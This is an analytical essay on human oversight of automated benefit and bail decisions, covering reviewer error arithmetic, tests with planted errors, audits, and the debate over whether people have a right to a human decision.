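If either reviewer can overturn a refusal, the office pays two salaries to remove three more errors than one reviewer would. If both must agree to overturn it, the result is worse than with one reviewer. The large gain comes from the third reviewer, who in this example is right five times out of six. She reads only the files on which the first two disagree, about 77 of them, so she has time to call the claimant. The second reviewer is useful mainly because her disagreement with the first shows which files need that extra time.

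The gain would probably be smaller, because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone. Ghanem describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Similarly, two caseworkers trained in the same office may both take an empty address field as a sign of fraud. They can also make the arrangement meaningless by agreeing between themselves to refuse every doubtful case, which would give them a high agreement rate. The EDPS suggests documenting agreement rates, which makes sense as long as nobody treats a high rate as a success.

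### Practice, and time to use it

Even experienced people can be misled by bad advice. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate.

Practice with the system's mistakes seems to help more. Sterz et al. and the EDPS both report research in which people who encountered errors during training became better at spotting them or less prone to automation bias. A benefits office could train new reviewers on 50 old files, 15 of them with a wrong recommendation, and go through each error they missed with them the same afternoon, since they may never get that feedback on real cases.

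Training can also make reviewers too suspicious. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 refusals, 100 of which are wrong. Training raises her catch rate from 30 to 40 percent but doubles her mistaken overrides from 2 to 4 percent. She now corrects 40 wrong refusals but overturns 36 right ones, leaving 96 errors instead of 88. The training would look successful if the trainer measured only the errors the reviewer caught.

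Lower caseloads are the most intuitively appealing measure, but perhaps the one with the least direct evidence. The EDPS bases its advice on time pressure partly on a study of decision support in aviation, which is of little use for judging how many benefit claims a person can assess in a day. Time pressure can certainly make review impossible, and Sterz and colleagues point out that in extreme cases it removes even the power to intervene, because the chance passes before anyone can act. But reviewers may spend extra time following hunches, and they can lose concentration when they have too little to do.

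An office that doesn't know whether its reviewers need more time per case could run a trial. It might randomly assign half its reviewers 150 cases a day and the other half 300, plant the same errors in both queues, and compare catch rates and mistaken overrides after a month. This would cost less than hiring twice as many reviewers on a guess. Lack of time may not be the problem, since reviewers who fear their supervisor will probably agree with the software however long they have.

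### Planting errors

Airports already test baggage screeners with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS checklist includes planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. The Dutch regulator calls the same idea "mystery shopping".

For the benefits office, a seeded case might be an old claim that the claimant won on appeal. The office changes the identifying details, attaches a recommendation to refuse, and puts the file in the ordinary queue. The software must stop any decision on it from reaching a real person. To test reviewers who rely on AI summaries, the office could remove a decisive detail from the summary, like the aunt's back room in the asylum example, so that only a reviewer who opens the transcript will find it.

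Suppose the office plants 40 errors over several weeks and reviewers catch 12, or 30 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval for the catch rate runs from roughly 18 to 45 percent. At the low end, reviewers could overturn only 2 percent of correct refusals before doing more harm than good, and at the high end 5 percent. If they overturn 3 percent, the office can't tell from this test whether their review helps. With 400 planted errors and 120 caught, the interval would narrow to about 26 to 35 percent.

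The office also has to measure mistaken overrides, so the test needs files where an expert has confirmed that refusal is right. If reviewers overturn the refusal in 6 of 300 such files, the rate is 2 percent, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 4 percent, which still includes the break-even point of 3.3 percent. Reliable testing therefore takes hundreds of files, and a small office may need a year or a partnership with other offices to gather enough.

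Using such a test to rank individual staff would be a mistake. If ten reviewers share the 40 planted errors, each sees four, and a reviewer who catches 30 percent of errors on average will miss all four about a quarter of the time by chance. Punishing that reviewer would also discourage the others. The Dutch regulator warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. In Poland's job centres, a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

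Managers can inflate the test results by planting errors that are easy to find, such as a birth date in 1874. Ghanem's measure for software helps here by dividing the rate at which a checker misses the system's own errors by the rate at which it misses errors planted independently. If reviewers miss 90 percent of the tool's real errors but 70 percent of planted ones, the ratio is about 1.3, and anything above 1 means that the checker shares some of the system's blind spots. Reviewers who catch only 10 percent of real errors and overturn 2 percent of correct refusals leave 108 errors in the thousand, compared with an estimate of 88 based on the planted errors.

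Staff can also game a test that uses planted errors by warning each other about a file that looks odd. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, staff may become more alert, which would make the results overstate how well they usually review cases but could benefit claimants while the extra alertness lasts.

### Auditing real decisions, and the clock

An office has to re-examine its real decisions to measure how reviewers handle the tool's own errors. The EDPS suggests sampling the logs, for example 10 percent of them, and including both positive and negative outcomes. A random tenth of the thousand cases would include only about five of the 48 overrides, which is too few to judge them. The office would learn more by having an expert re-examine all 48 overrides and a random tenth of the 952 refusals, or 143 files.

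On average, the expert would find that 30 of the overrides were right and 18 wrong, and that seven of the 95 sampled refusals were wrong. The sample was a tenth of the refusals, so seven errors in it imply about 70 uncorrected errors in all, which means reviewers corrected 30 out of about 100. This method estimates the catch rate without seeded cases. It is about as imprecise as the test with 40 seeded cases, because it rests on those seven refusals, and it works only where a right answer exists. An expert can determine whether a claimant met the legal conditions for a benefit, but not whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. She should also work without seeing the software's recommendation or the reviewer's decision, and preferably for a different manager. Otherwise she may repeat their mistakes and report no problems.

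Checking how long reviewers spend on each case takes much less work than running a seeded test. A reviewer who decides 300 cases in a seven-hour day, without a break, has 84 seconds for each. If a typical claim runs to ten pages and a page takes two minutes to read, reading a claim properly takes 20 minutes. Reading 300 would take 100 hours, or more than 14 reviewers working a full day, so the timing alone shows that this one person isn't reading the files.

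The Dutch regulator rightly says that there is no ideal time per case. Measuring review time can show that a reviewer had too little time to review a case, but not that the review was good. Averages also hide how reviewers divide their time. A reviewer who averages 84 seconds per case may spend five seconds on each of 270 cases and more than 13 minutes on each of the other 30. That could be sensible if the 270 are simple. But if the reviewer chose the 30 because the software marked them as doubtful, the software's marking determined whose files were read.

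If managers set a minimum review time, reviewers will leave files open while they do other things. Records of which documents reviewers opened are harder to fake, but staff can still click through pages without reading them. Review times are more useful for identifying impossible workloads than for setting targets.

### When review fails the test

A poor test result can have several causes, so an office should look for the cause before it orders more training. It can watch a few reviewers work through test cases and ask them what they noticed. If they spotted the planted errors but approved the refusals anyway, they may lack authority or fear the consequences. If they never opened the relevant document, the problem may be a lack of time or the layout of the screen. If they read everything and still got it wrong, they need more expertise, or someone else should make the decision.

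When too many overrides are mistaken, managers could tell reviewers to override the tool only for a definite fact that it lacked or got wrong, and to send other doubts to a specialist. This would prevent some correct overrides along with a larger number of mistaken ones. The office should then test again, because reviewers may learn to describe their hunches as facts.

When reviewers miss too many errors, fixing the tool may prevent more of them than improving the review. If 40 of the 70 wrong refusals that reviewers missed involve a payslip the software failed to read, one software fix removes more errors than the reviewer does. The EDPS recommends looking for root causes rather than a scapegoat after a failure, and giving reviewers authority to stop the whole system when they suspect a common fault. A caseworker who notices the fourth unread payslip in a morning should be able to halt refusals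 until someone has investigated.

Until then, the office can let the software recommend approvals and send every proposed refusal to staff who decide without it. That will create a backlog, which also harms claimants. If the office can neither fix the software nor staff the review, it should stop using the software for refusals.

None of these repairs helps the people the office has already wrongly refused, and auditing a tenth of the files finds only a few of them. The office could write to everyone it refused while the review was failing, list in plain language the facts behind each refusal, and offer to reopen the claim.

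## Should a person decide at all if the system is more accurate?

A benefits office that tests its human review may find that reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, even after retraining. Its managers will then reasonably ask why claimants should put up with the extra mistakes and whether the software should decide alone.

### Formulas against experts

Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg supports human judgement, but Meehl expected formulas to beat experts in general. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* drew on 136 studies that compared expert judgement with formulas as ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. The formula was almost always at least as accurate. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis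 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Formulas therefore had no large advantage in most studies, but even when the two are equally accurate, the formula is preferable if the expert costs more.

Kuncel (2013) reports that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it into a decision. The data in Grove and Meehl's comparison could include an interviewer's ratings. A caseworker might therefore talk to the claimant, record what she learns, and leave the final calculation to a formula. The research is a stronger reason to take the final decision away from caseworkers than to stop them meeting claimants.

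Formulas are also consistent. Until 2005, American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reports that after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, sentencing differences between judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. According to one study he cites, a defendant assigned a harsh judge could receive six extra months. Huq concedes that calling such differences unjustified requires some idea of what punishment is for. Still, it is hard to think of a theory of punishment that would justify six extra months because of which judge was assigned.

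Huq cites work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues as evidence that machine learning can make fewer errors than judges in bail decisions. He also cites an estimate from domestic violence cases that letting a model choose whom to release could reduce repeat offending from 20 percent to 10 percent among those released. Critics doubt that anyone can predict violence by a particular person. Field studies of overrides have had mixed results, but most of the bail judges in the best study did worse than the algorithm they overrode.

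If the software is more accurate, an office that insists on human decisions will refuse some sick people whom the software would have paid. Those people are entitled to ask how they benefited from having a person decide.

### What "more accurate" takes for granted

Software can be more accurate than a person only at predicting something that somebody has defined and recorded. If an office trains a tool on its past decisions about who is too ill to work, the tool's accuracy is how often it matches those decisions, including any made by officials who disbelieved people with chronic pain. If wrongly refused claimants seldom appealed, their refusals will be recorded as correct, and the tool will score well by repeating them.

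A tool's predictions also depend on the future resembling the past. A tool may have learned that people with a certain condition rarely return to work, but a new treatment could make that untrue. Huq would confine machine decisions to high-volume tasks with enough historical data, which still include many decisions on welfare, hiring, bail and sentencing. He excludes moral questions and questions of cause, such as whom a training course would help, because current tools mostly find correlations.

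An average can hide who suffers from the errors. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people in one group will break the terms of bail, and 20 of every 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. Its flags are correct 80 percent of the time in both groups. Yet it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would have kept to the terms, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, so such people are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group. Huq points out that the common measures of false alarms cannot all be made equal across groups, and that human decisions have the same problem and more errors overall.

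The claim that a system is more accurate may be false, or true only of an outcome that few people care about. But sometimes it will be true and relevant, and the case for a human decision then needs grounds other than accuracy. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that people who would replace flawed humans with machines overlook the emotional and moral considerations special to decisions about people.

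### Treating someone as an individual

Individual justice is the idea that an official should judge each person on the facts of her own case rather than on how similar people have behaved. In research by Reuben Binns and colleagues that Huq quotes, some people thought it unfair for a system to make any important decision from past data.

Huq replies that human judgement depends on generalisations too. A caseworker who believes that back pain usually clears up within a year is also drawing on past cases, but on fewer of them and from memory. Software can use more facts about a claimant than a busy official can. Governments also base seat belt and vaccination rules on evidence about whole populations, and few people feel that these rules wrong them as individuals.

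His discussion of blame for past conduct is more favourable to individual justice. In one example, a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The laptop's owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. If the screen is not in fact blue, the owner is unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight, because only her belief depended on the screen's colour at that moment.

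Suppose that nine in ten claimants with a certain pattern of bank transfers are committing fraud by hiding income. Software that accuses everyone with this pattern will be right 90 percent of the time. But it will also accuse Ruth, an honest claimant who fits the pattern because her sister sends her money for her children's shoes. Her honesty could not have protected her, which Huq treats mainly as a loss of deterrence and therefore the state's concern. That seems too narrow, because Ruth has an interest in not being punished for what other people usually do. However, protecting that interest requires evidence about her own transfers, and software could ask for her sister's bank statement as well as an official could.

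### Being heard and given reasons

Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq thinks such stories mislead, because a reviewer who corrects one applicant's result may wrongly change the result for several others. People with false stories will also appeal, and officials cannot easily tell them from people like Taylor. Wealth, knowledge and social class will probably influence who appeals. He adds that where the law specifies in advance which facts are relevant, a new consideration cannot change the outcome. But Taylor was correcting a fact the system had wrong, not raising a new consideration. Such an error matters under even the most rigid rule, and she could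 most easily supply the correct fact.

Being heard may also benefit people when the decision goes against them. Huq cites Tom Tyler's research linking a chance to speak to an official with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, though other researchers have recently challenged that evidence.

Huq observes that officials often give no reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also thinks a well-designed algorithm contains reasons, because its designers chose its aims and data deliberately. But those are reasons for having the system, and Ruth wants to know why it refused her claim.

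An official's signature does not guarantee such reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence, cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the draft or, if she disagreed, revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. In five minutes she could read the draft but hardly the transcript as well, so the claimant might receive reasons from a referee who had formed none of her own. An automated letter that named a missing document would help the claimant more, because she could then send the document.

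### Mercy and dignity

Mercy means treating someone more leniently than the rules require. Huq considers it a poor foundation for a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. A man who missed a deadline because his son was dying has no right to more time, yet he can reasonably want somebody to have the power to grant it. Designers can program an exception for bereavement, but they won't think of every good reason for leniency. The discretion that allows mercy also allows favouritism, which Boston's housing officials practised. An agency could guard against this by giving the power to a few named people and publishing figures on whom they help.

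Huq distrusts appeals to dignity, a word that Supreme Court justices have used in five different senses. He also doubts that dealing with an official gives people more dignity, since the official may be a powerful stranger who discusses their flaws openly, or may simply dislike them. Some claimants would much rather disclose incontinence on a web form than to a man in person.

Crootof and colleagues separate two versions of the argument from dignity. The strong version holds that the mere presence of a human shows respect. The weaker one, which they find more palatable, holds that a human helps by doing something, such as taking account of unusual circumstances or letting the person contest the result. The weaker version is much better, because someone who glances at a file for five seconds would satisfy the strong one.

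Crootof and colleagues warn against assuming that adding a person wherever a machine is weak gives an agency the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A combined system has problems of its own, and the right person for one role may be wrong for another. For example, someone who grants mercy needs few cases and wide powers, while an error checker needs many cases, narrow powers and regular testing. They take no joint position on whether some decisions should belong to humans alone, partly because they could not agree.

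### A right to a better decision

Huq concludes that none of these arguments supports a general right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) sums up his alternative as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Huq favours a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He would focus on audits and better data instead of case-by-case review.

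One correction then helps everybody, including people who never complain, which is a great advantage. Huq worries that correcting individual cases could delay a proper repair of the system. But Ruth would find such a right hard to use. To show that a system is badly calibrated, she would need thousands of other people's records, whereas she already has her sister's bank statement. Individual complaints can also show an agency that its system needs repair, as Huq partly accepts when he calls them a possible diagnostic tool.

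Ji objects that Huq and most of his opponents, like most researchers on oversight, usually ask whether the judge, doctor or caseworker exercises sound judgement. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape the decision. An office that took this seriously would test claimants as well as reviewers. It could ask 100 people why their claims were refused, and count how many named the right fact and knew how to dispute it.

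Ji worries particularly about people with little money and few trusted advisers, for whom a mistaken recommendation can use up time and opportunities they won't get back. He wants institutions to record the assumptions behind a recommendation, offer second chances, and help people regain options they lost because of it. Restoring Ruth's benefit after a year would therefore not be enough if she had dropped out of a course in the meantime. Ji's argument helps explain why even a perfect reviewer might still leave a claimant powerless, but it is philosophical and hasn't been tested in a trial. He also doesn't say how much accuracy an agency should give up for these protections.

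### Four ways to decide a claim

Suppose 10,000 people a year claim a disability benefit and 6,000 of them are entitled to it. An official working alone takes an hour per claim and is right 85 percent of the time. With the software's advice, she takes half an hour and is right 88 percent of the time. The software alone is right 90 percent of the time. These accuracy rates are the same for people who are entitled and people who are not.

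If the software decides, anyone it refuses can appeal to an official. The official spends two hours on the case, can reverse the result and is right 85 percent of the time. A fifth of the people wrongly refused and a tenth of those rightly refused file an appeal.

An office that rejects the tool can return to having officials make the assessment unaided, or it can stop making the assessment. The last row of the table shows the second option, in which the office pays anyone with a doctor's certificate. Checking a certificate takes ten minutes, and 95 percent of entitled people and 40 percent of those not entitled can get one.

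| Arrangement | Entitled people refused (of 6,000) | Others paid (of 4,000) | Staff hours | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official decides alone | 900 | 600 | 10,000 | 10 weeks |
| An official decides with advice | 720 | 480 | 5,000 | 5 weeks |
| The software decides, with a right of appeal | 498 | 454 | 960 | 1 day, plus 8 weeks for an appeal |
| No tool, and a certificate is enough | 300 | 1,600 | 1,667 | 1 week |

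These numbers are invented to illustrate the choice an office faces. The software with an appeal makes the fewest errors in total and takes the least staff time, but 480 of the 498 entitled people it leaves without money never appealed. Some will have been too ill, and others won't have understood the letter or will have missed it, as people in Michigan missed the fraud questionnaires.

The office could automatically have an official review all 4,200 refusals, which would take 8,400 hours. The official would approve 510 of the 600 entitled people whom the software refused, but would also wrongly pay 540 others. Total errors would rise from 1,000 without any review to 1,030. This illustrates Huq's objection to human review, which depends on counting both errors equally. If refusing a sick person is at least 6 percent worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify, the review does more good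 than harm.

Paying on a doctor's certificate protects entitled people best. It is better than letting the software decide, with a right of appeal, when a wrongful refusal is more than about six times as bad as a wrongful payment. But doctors then decide who gets paid, and they may find it awkward to refuse their own patients.

The arrangements also give claimants different standing. An official who decides alone can listen to Ruth and ask about her bad weeks, though she waits ten weeks and the result may depend on who gets her file. When the official is advised by a score, Ruth may talk to the same person without learning that the score counted against her. When the software decides, she has nobody to talk to at first, but on appeal she gets two hours with someone who hasn't already decided against her. With a certificate, she doesn't have to persuade the office of anything.

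On these figures, the software with an appeal looks best for most offices, provided they use some of the saved time to contact people who don't appeal. Phoning all 4,200 refused claimants for half an hour each would take 2,100 hours. The person phoning could read out the facts behind the refusal and lodge an appeal during the call. But if the software were right only 80 percent of the time, it would refuse 1,200 entitled people before any appeals, and the office should go back to having officials decide.

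### What people say they want

*'Not a chatbot'* (Tilo, 2026) reports a poll of more than 3,000 workers by Staffmark Group, a staffing company. On a scale from 0 (an all-digital hiring experience) to 100 (an all-human one), the overall score was 71. Seventy percent wanted people to lead the stage between application and interview, when many employers use software to sort candidates. The preference for people was much weaker for searching and applying for jobs, where 53 percent wanted a human-led process and 47 percent a technology-led one.

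Tilo gives the scale and the stages but not the exact questions, and a staffing company has a commercial interest in the answer. Respondents also weren't told how often each option would make mistakes. Someone who prefers a human-led process could change her mind if she learned that it would wrongly reject more people like her.

People sometimes prefer human decisions even when they are less accurate. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city went back to relying on human judgement and found far fewer of them, according to Huq. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered far more to them whether the data had been gathered for that decision or compiled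 by a third party. An agency that considers only who decides may therefore overlook people's greater concern about where the data came from.

Public opinion could create a right to a human decision even if Huq has the better argument. Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights partly by pointing to broad political support. But public support for human decisions may fade. The Regulatory Review suggests that people may eventually call for decisions by AI, and Huq thinks that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to the next generation.

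A more useful poll would ask people to choose between specific arrangements, such as an answer from the system in a day with a one in ten chance of a wrongful refusal, or an answer from an official in ten weeks with a chance of roughly one in seven. It should also include people who have already been refused, since they know what it is like to look for someone to phone about the decision.
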